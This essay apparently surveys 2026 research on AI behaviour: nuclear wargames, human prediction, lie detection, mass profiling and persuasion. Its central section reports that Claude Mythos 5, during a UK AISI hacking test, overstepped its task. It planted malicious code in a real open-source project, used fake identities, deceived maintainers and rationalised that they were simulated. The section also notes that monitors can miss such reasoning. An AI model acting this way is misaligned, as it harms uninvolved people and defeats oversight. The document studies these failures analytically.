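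The rules also help explain why nobody made concessions. A side that chose a lower action than its opponent lost territory, and territory decided who won. In one scenario, the briefing added that a state that backed down would lose its allies. But the rules did not force anyone to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

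As *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* argues, accidents also pushed the results towards escalation, because they could only make an action more aggressive. They happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three strategic wars. The totals still count their effects as the model's own behaviour, so GPT-5.2 appears to have started strategic wars that it never chose. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, the next level of escalation.

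League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested how much a game's objective affects escalation. In their wargame, AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they cannot tell whether the objective or the open choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

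Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, emphasize training more. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model that learns from this material would get a distorted picture of how leaders decide.

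The two explanations are compatible, since an objective can elicit behaviour a model learned in training. Jensen and colleagues found signs of both. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Telling GPT-5.2 that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic strike was possible raised its rate of such choices by only 4 percentage points, so alarming language alone is unlikely to explain how much the model changed under Payne's deadlines.

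### People in similar games

No people played Payne's game, so the comparison with 1962 is between leaders who could have died, along with millions of others, and models that could only lose a game. People might also use nuclear weapons freely if the worst outcome were a low score. League and Dawson note that wargames push human players strongly towards action in a way that real crises do not. But a model might not be more careful if the consequences were real, since one attacked a real software project during a security test.

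Studies that include people have mixed results. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed.

Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations with more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when one side was about to lose a regional war. The most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. In Keay's exercises with human players, regional defeat also appeared to be the most likely trigger for nuclear use. But Keay had built lessons from human exercises into the simulations, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence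 than it seems.

A simpler game allows a closer comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play in pairs as rival AI developers. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, with a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead when the race ended won a prize of 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything:

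chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Taking some risk can make sense even when the maximum is 90 per cent. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safely, a player who does the same shares the prize and finishes with 59 points. A player who plays unsafely once wins the race and can expect 99 points on average, while one who plays unsafely every round can expect 12.

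People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had chosen it, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind also made them more likely to choose it. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this as a fear of falling behind. Fear can evidently make people take risks as well as avoid them, which is another reason to doubt that a lack of fear explains what GPT-5.2 did when it was losing.

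In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared these people with seven models playing the same game.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Four of the seven models took fewer risks than people on average. Claude Opus 5 also responded to the level of danger far more than people did, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players varied much more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People used all of them, while each Claude model used almost only two.

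The models may not have understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, not one of the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. A player that loses track of its position can make mistakes that look like boldness or caution.

The models' risk-taking was also easy to change. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing the player as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, hardly predicted how they played.

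## A security test in which a model attacked a real software project

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by real people while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the model's hacking skills. In a wargame, by contrast, a model can reasonably assume that nobody will die. Researchers have since replayed the attack hundreds of times with different information about the target, which helps show whether the model missed the danger or disregarded it.

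### The test and the attack

The task was to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It gave them no specific instruction against deceiving people.

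Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then found that a machine in the test contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and decided to plant malware in a project there to try to get the machine to download it. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

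Mythos 5 opened an account, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human user. When an outside developer examined some of the code and warned the maintainers, Mythos 5 created another fake identity to vouch for the change. It replied, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). It also told a reviewer that the problems were an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

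The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A maintainer refused the change, and the run ended when Mythos 5 used up its allowance of text. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The software developer Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions explain how an attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same freedom. The faulty instructions are also only part of the explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly.

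### Replaying the attack

When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model summarises its record and continues from the summary. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which is based on experiments with one of these summaries. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

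They took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with "people", then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were not authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated responses from the internet so that nobody was at risk.

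The researchers ran the test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The extra information did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attempted or prepared a further attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is probably at least 86 per cent.

The researchers also stopped the test at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about its target. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope. More clarifications made these answers more common, but the attacks continued as before.

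When the researchers added a direct order to the 16 clarifications, in a section headed "do not attack", Mythos 5 attacked much less often, in 3 of 25 runs, so it was capable of acting on what the summary said. It is alarming that it still attacked in three runs, though the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

A weakness of this experiment is that even the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 was working from contradictory notes. It may have followed the plan just because it was in the summary. That would still be a serious fault in a system that people trust to work alone for days, because the summary of a long project will often contain an old plan alongside new facts that undermine it.

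Anthropic ran its own replays, starting from different points in the original record. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Starting point | Attacked with the original record | Attacked with a record edited to show possible harm or real people |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 83% | 13% |
| During the attack | 98% | 95% |

Anthropic prevented most attacks by editing the model's reasoning early on to note that its actions might harm real people. Once an attack was under way, showing the model that the developers were real had almost no effect. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". AISI's results fit this, because its replays also began after Mythos 5 had first approached the maintainer.

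### Unnoticed, unimportant or unreal

Mythos 5 might not have noticed the possible harm, might have noticed it and given it little weight, or might have thought that the target was part of the test. A simple formula shows how these explanations differ:

value of attacking = gain − weight × chance the target is real × harm

A model that doesn't notice the harm leaves out everything after the minus sign. If it notices the harm but hardly cares, the weight it gives the harm is close to zero. If it thinks the situation is a test, the chance it gives to the target being real is close to zero. The attack looks worthwhile to the model in all three cases, so we can't tell the cause from the attack alone. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 weighs anything this way, but the formula helps interpret the replays, because most of the clarifications should have raised the chance it gave to the target being real.

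A failure to notice the harm would explain the start of the attack well. A reminder about harm cut the rate from 83 to 13 per cent, so the model probably hadn't been giving the harm much thought. In AISI's replays, Järviniemi and colleagues also found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. But a failure to notice is a poor explanation for what happened later, when the harm was stated in the summary itself.

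When asked, Mythos 5 correctly said that the attack was harmful, but it may not have worked this out while attacking. Asking a model whether an attack would hurt someone makes it consider the question. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model gave the harm little weight. Models in the household tests showed the same gap.

Indifference also doesn't explain why the model continued the attack when it had nothing to gain. According to one of the 16 clarifications, the planted code would not help Mythos 5 reach the data it was looking for. If the model had accepted this, the gain in the formula would have been zero, and even slight concern for the maintainer would have stopped it.

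The model's own words directly support the explanation that it **took the situation for a test**. In one replay, Mythos 5 noticed that a real person was using a discussion page and still called the setup "presumably staged". When the researchers told it to investigate whether the maintainer was real, it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded the opposite.

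Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were bad, however. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers often use such files. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the correct year. Mythos 5 also argued that a legitimate exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

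Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, even though its own observations mostly contradicted this. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, another model judged whether the new evidence linked the maintainer to the test. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence in six, and evidence for a link in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it continue. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was false, though they lack the information about Anthropic's training they would need to test this. Motivated reasoning is the most convincing explanation for the later part of the attack. Mythos 5 probably gave little thought to harm at first, and then treated the target as simulated because it was already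 attacking.

A mistaken belief was more understandable in some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. The general instructions AISI has published for its test contain no such assurance.

### Other models and newer ones

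Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. This mismatch between what the models said and did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly attacked despite saying yes.

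To see whether the original incident was a fluke, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran each several times with eight models. In each challenge, a model could try to solve its task by attacking an outside software project.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
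| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring. It held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ran out of room before finishing.

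Newer Claude models behaved much better in both investigations. In Anthropic's replays, they began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models more often suspected they were being tested, which could have made them behave better than they otherwise would.

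That suspicion gives a model a reason to stop, whereas believing that the target is fake gives it an excuse to continue. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that the challenge might be a test of its conduct. GPT-6 Astra said, correctly, in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Its 32 per cent may therefore not be a good guide to what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the limits of its task.

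### What the difference means for the triviality claim

If a model attacks because it judges the attack harmless, it has made a factual mistake that better evidence or reasoning ought to correct. If it correctly judges the attack harmful and goes ahead anyway, making it more intelligent would not help unless its priorities also changed. Until then, somebody else would have to block the attack.

Both models would be treating a hazardous task as trivial, but Mythos 5 doesn't neatly fit either description. It could judge the attack correctly when asked, but that judgement had little influence on what it did, and during the attack it often argued itself into the opposite view. A question-only safety test could have missed the problem. Reading the model's reasoning can also miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier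 Mythos 5 incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

According to the triviality claim, AI would be careless because its tasks are easy, but Mythos 5 found its task extremely hard. It turned to the GitHub project after the permitted methods had failed, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Similarly, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in the simulated wars when it was about to lose.

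Greater ability may still have made the attack more likely, because a model that holds back only when it predicts failure will stop holding back as it becomes more skilled. The share of runs in which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability partly explains this rise and the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The later Claude models did not follow this pattern, either because Anthropic had trained them better or because they detected that somebody was checking.

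## Predicting people and reading what they hide

Claude Mythos 5 tried to fool the maintainers of a real software project and failed because one of them refused its change, but one refusal is poor evidence about how well AI understands people. Psychologists and economists have better evidence from experiments that compare models' judgements of people with people's own. The models do best at predicting choices, where they often beat specialists' theories. They are less good at telling whether someone is lying, and some of the training that makes them useful also makes them worse at predicting people.

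### Centaur

Most theories in psychology cover one kind of task, such as weighing gains against losses or learning which of two slot machines pays more. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many such tasks with one model, Centaur.

They started from Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as plain text. Each transcript contained the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant chose. The whole collection covers more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues then trained the model to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript, and measured its errors with a standard formula:

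error = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the option the person chose)

For a choice between two options, a model that always assigns each a 50 per cent probability has an error of 0.69, while one that always assigns 80 per cent to the chosen option has an error of 0.22.

Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of Centaur's training data, then tested the model on them. Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialised formulas in almost every experiment. It also handled some new tasks: a familiar game with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships; a gambling game with three options instead of the two in the training data; and logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

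Critics object that Centaur fits people's choices without explaining them. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) gave it tasks that expose human limits. It recalled up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven, and they got it to produce reaction times of one millisecond. A theory of human memory that allowed 256 digits would be useless. Someone who only wants to predict which gamble a person will pick may not mind the lack of a theory, but has reason to worry that the model can go so badly wrong when the task changes.

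*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) raises a related doubt. When its experiments removed the instructions from several tasks or replaced them with an order to give a fixed answer, Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. It may therefore rely heavily on patterns in the choices themselves. If a participant picked the left-hand slot machine in nine of the last ten rounds, anyone can make a decent guess about the next round without knowing what the machines pay or what the participant wants.

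This doesn't make the predictions less accurate. It matters most to the modelling claim in situations with no record to go on, such as a negotiation with a stranger. Centaur's success on new tasks is some evidence that it captures more than people's habits, though a game with three slot machines is fairly similar to a game with two.

### Experiments and individuals

Researchers tested Centaur against psychologists' formulas, and others have tested models against human forecasters. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others don't, and researchers compare the two groups' answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer as different Americans would, with and without the message, and took the difference as its forecast. Across 70 experiments with more than 100,000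 participants, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. They did at least as well on unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about, and human forecasters did no better than the model. But GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large, an error that doesn't lower the correlation.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and tested whether they could pick the real one. Models were right 81 per cent of the time on average and neuroscientists 63 per cent, while guessing would give 50. Only some of the studies were about behaviour, and others were about cells and circuits, so the gap is better evidence that models know the research literature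 than that they know people. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

Predicting one person is harder than predicting an average, because individual quirks no longer cancel out. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's own 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers only 81 per cent of the time. That makes the model about 85 per cent as accurate at predicting their answers as they were at repeating them (0.69 / 0.81).

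This scoring is fair, since no forecaster could predict answers that people change from one fortnight to the next. But a model given only a few facts about a person, such as age, sex, race and politics, scored about 71 per cent on the same scale. Most of the accuracy came from what similar people tend to say, and the two-hour interview added about 14 points.

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) described people much more briefly. They gave a language model a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and had it play classic economic games, including tests of trust and willingness to take risks. They then looked for the profile that made the model's choices most like a given person's. Five traits with five levels each allow 3,125 possible profiles, but the people they studied individually fell into fewer than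 a dozen clusters. Some were both strategic and risk-seeking, but no cluster was both highly strategic and highly risk-averse.

In a harder test, Jackson and colleagues left out one of a person's games, chose a profile based on the others, and had the model play the missing one. For almost all of the 1,734 people in this part of the study, the result compared well with the predictions of statistical models trained on other people's play in that game. Across the full data, from 78,657 people in more than 35 countries, the three traits of risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to closely match the overall pattern of choices.

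Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't show that the model has captured people's motives. A profile with "Trust: 4" may work because the word steers the model towards the right choices, whether or not trust motivated the person. The same objection applies to Centaur, but psychologists can at least test a profile written in ordinary words.

None of these studies of individuals included a human who knew the person. *Who are you?* (2026) did, in a game where an AI and a friend of the target each pretended to be the target and an interrogator chose which of the two was the real person. The interrogator chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. This is suggestive, but random guessing would pick the AI in at least 7 of 10 rounds about 17 per cent of the time. Friends were fairly good impersonators, since in 30 earlier rounds with only humans, interrogators picked the real person over an impersonator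 just 57 per cent of the time.

### Lies

Detecting lies is a harder test of understanding, because the liar is trying to mislead the observer. People are bad at it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In a study by AISI, people in 5,060 conversations either told the truth about a personal fact or lied about it. A press account gives these results:

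| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 53% |
| Best frontier models | about 57% |
| Open models with special training | up to 74% |

Frontier models are the most capable general models of their time, and open models are those anyone can download and train further. If half of the speakers lied, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the best general models would correctly judge about four more conversations in a hundred than people would. That advantage would matter over thousands of conversations but would hardly be noticeable in one.

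Special training added about 17 more points. Practice at the task evidently matters more here than general ability, as it did when a small trained model judged exam questions better than the GPT models. The training also makes the comparison with people less fair, because the people had not studied thousands of labelled lies, and some might improve if they did.

Even a model that is right 74 per cent of the time would be hard to use where lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, and the model correctly judges 74 per cent of both the lies and the truths, it flags 37 lies and 247 true statements. Only 13 per cent of the flagged statements are lies, so an employer or police force that acted on them would mostly punish honest people.

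In *Lie detection and language models*, the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026) reports that a language model identified how speakers really felt about someone with up to 94 per cent accuracy. The data came from 80 people recruited by researchers at Miami University. Each described someone they liked, once honestly and once while pretending to dislike them, and did the reverse for someone they disliked. The model reached 94 per cent only when it had enough information about the case.

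The design probably makes the task easier. Each speaker talks about one person they like and one they dislike, so a model that knows this and sees statements about both only has to decide which is which. Several weak clues can then add up to a confident answer. In ordinary life, a listener often has a single statement and can't assume that the speaker likes anyone. The speakers also had little to lose if their lies failed, unlike a suspect or a spy.

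### Secrets

An observer who can ask questions has an advantage over one who only listens, because answers can contradict one another. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models as questioners. Its Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk by team member Gausen, describes games in which 16,000 people talked to a partner who might be an AI. The players had an incentive to keep information from the partner if it was one. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but the talk gives no success rates.

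The word may be right, but the games mix two skills, passing as human and working out what somebody is hiding. Players would guard their secrets less carefully if they took the AI for a person, so an AI that passed as human could win without being especially good at the second skill. Both skills would help a system manipulate people, but only the second is evidence that it reads them well.

AI can sometimes profile a person without asking them anything. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from public online sources. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts about as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read dossiers on themselves rated them highly accurate, and their median estimate was that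 a human would need 30 hours to produce one.

Some of the findings came from combining facts that had seemed harmless separately. The agent found signs that one volunteer's current relationship might go back to 2017. It also found that the volunteer had been with a former partner from 2017 to 2019. The overlap exposed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden. In another case, a family's email domain, kw23.ch, revealed a home address, because "kw" stood for the street, Kirchweg, and 23 was the house number. The volunteer doubted that the address appeared anywhere online and wrote that the agent "must have puzzled it out by itself".

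Paleka and colleagues say that the agent made discoveries like these only occasionally. They depend more on patience and broad knowledge than on insight into character, and the professionals found about as much overall. But the agent is cheaper, so an investigator can afford to look into more people. If a professional charged $900 for an answer and the agent's cost $50, a government with $9 million could ask one question about 180,000 people instead of 10,000. People with a long paper trail and no enemies rich enough to hire a detective have the most to lose.

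### Thinking about what an opponent thinks

In a contest, an opponent changes their behaviour to avoid being predictable. Each player then has to consider what the other expects, and this reasoning can go on for several levels. For example, if Anna and Ben are playing rock-paper-scissors and Ben has just played rock, Anna has to consider what Ben expects her to play next.

| Level | Player | Reasoning | Move |
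|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ben | I'll play rock again. | Rock |
| 1 | Anna | You'll play rock again. | Paper |
| 2 | Ben | You think I'll play rock again. | Scissors |
| 3 | Anna | You think that I think you'll play rock again. | Rock |

The best reply is one level above the opponent, and going further can give a worse result. If Ben repeats rock, Anna wins at level 1 with paper but only draws at level 3 with rock. One round can't show how deeply a player is thinking, because levels 0 and 3 lead to the same move. It takes many rounds to work out an opponent's level and adjust to it.

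*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games of this kind. In the first, the player was an employee who chose each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that tracked the player's habits and accounted for the player tracking its habits too. The models played either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

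| Model | Average points, ordinary instructions | Average points, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

People averaged somewhere between 26.6 and 27.8. GPT-5 and the predicting version of GPT-4.1 scored about the same, and the other five combinations did significantly worse.

Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement from predicting first to better reasoning about the opponent. Their figures make this doubtful for two of the three models. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models scored far higher than before. They may have improved mainly by repeating themselves less. Across the people and models in the study, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, but the strength of that link is very uncertain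 because there were only eight groups.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z because language models choose some of the usual names more often than others. The computer opponent played 40 rounds at each of levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 adjusted its level as the opponent became more sophisticated, and it did better than the human players.

The comparison favored GPT-5 because people had three seconds to choose in each round and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received a written history of the game and had no such deadline. People with notes and more time might have closed part of the gap. The opponent in both games was also a program, though the people believed they were playing against another person. The experiment showed that GPT-5 could figure out a program that reasons in neat levels, but did not test it against human opponents, who get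 bored, follow hunches and misremember.

### What people do and what they approve of

The models that most people use look less impressive when tested against real human decisions. Companies first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, which turns it into an assistant. The second step could make the model worse at predicting human behaviour, because people approve of fairness and patience more reliably than they practise them.

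In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer. They showed both models the record of a game up to a human player's decision and noted the probability each model gave to each possible answer. For example, if a model gave 45 per cent to "accept", 15 per cent to "reject" and the rest to irrelevant words, its prediction was 45 / (45 + 15), or a 75 per cent chance of acceptance. They then measured how closely these predictions followed 10,050 real human decisions.

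| Game | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the assistant predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to believe a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games of cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |

These games last several rounds, so players can punish, forgive and build a reputation. The seller in the second game profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad, and meets the buyer again up to 20 times. A buyer who has just paid for a bad product may angrily refuse the next offer even if it is probably a good one. An assistant that expects people to behave reasonably will fail to predict that refusal.

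The result reversed when players had no history to react to. In games that people played only once, assistants predicted better in about four pairs for every one that went the other way. They also did better on simple choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games. People stay closer to economic theory in one-time games, and so do assistants. Textbooks also discuss such games at length, which may have helped.

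Base models still predicted people better than assistants did when Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, winning 105 pairs to 3 in the games where they tried this. The advantage also grew with model size, so making assistants larger seems unlikely to remove it.

The count of 213 wins to 22 records which model of each pair predicted better but not by how much, so many of the wins could be narrow. The method also takes each model's immediate guess, and an assistant that could first reason in writing about a buyer's likely anger might close some of the gap. No humans made predictions, so an assistant that loses to its base model could still predict better than a person. A developer that wanted to predict people could use the base model, so the weakness limits the assistants that the public talks to more than it limits the developer.

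### Reading

Like language models, readers predict upcoming words, and they read a word faster when it is easy to predict. Psychologists express this with a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model's probabilities are like a reader's, the reader should spend more time on words that have a higher surprisal under the model.

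For years, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that this happened because models had become better than people at predicting text. In their example, a sentence names the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model has learned that the answer is Tupelo and gives that word a high probability, but many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it, so they slow down when they reach it.

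Suppose, using invented numbers, that each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to reading time. If the model gives Tupelo a probability of one half and a typical reader gives it 1 in 1,024, the model's probability implies a delay of 4 milliseconds, but the reader's delay is 40. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that models underestimate how much proper names surprise readers in this way, and that larger models do so more. Models learn from far more words than people do. A child who speaks English has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many.

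The other half of their explanation is that models have better memory for the text. A model can look back at every earlier word without any of them fading. When a passage repeats, it may give the repeated words a probability close to 1, whereas people's reading speeds up much less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also stumble over "The old man the boat" (meaning that old people crew the boat), because they take "man" for a noun and have to start again when the sentence doesn't work. Models show only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep both readings available until the rest of the sentence shows which is right.

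Some experimental evidence supports the memory explanation. Models match reading times better when they are trained on less text or when researchers restrict their access to earlier words. A moderate amount of biology or physics text helps a model match readers who are experts in those subjects, but too much makes the match worse.

All of this uses the model's own expectations as a stand-in for the reader's, so it tests how much the model resembles a reader. A system can know a lot about people without resembling them. A model that is certain of Tupelo may still be able to say, if asked, that most readers won't know it. But models do badly at the nearest equivalent, judging the difficulty of exam questions, where newer models called many of the hard questions easy. It therefore isn't safe to assume that they would correct for what readers don't know.

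Oh and Linzen want researchers to build models with memories more like people's. One starting point is BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about 40 per cent of them from speech to children or text written for children. These models learn a good deal of grammar, but nobody yet knows whether they forget enough to read like people.

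## Persuasion contests between AI and expert humans

A system that predicts people's choices may still be bad at changing those choices, and some critics doubt that AI will ever persuade people much better than a skilled person can. The best known are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and remain a tool that people control.

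### The human-limits argument

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers beat people so easily at chess because people are slow. But they think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". In the simplest case, no person or AI, however intelligent, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.

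From this, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

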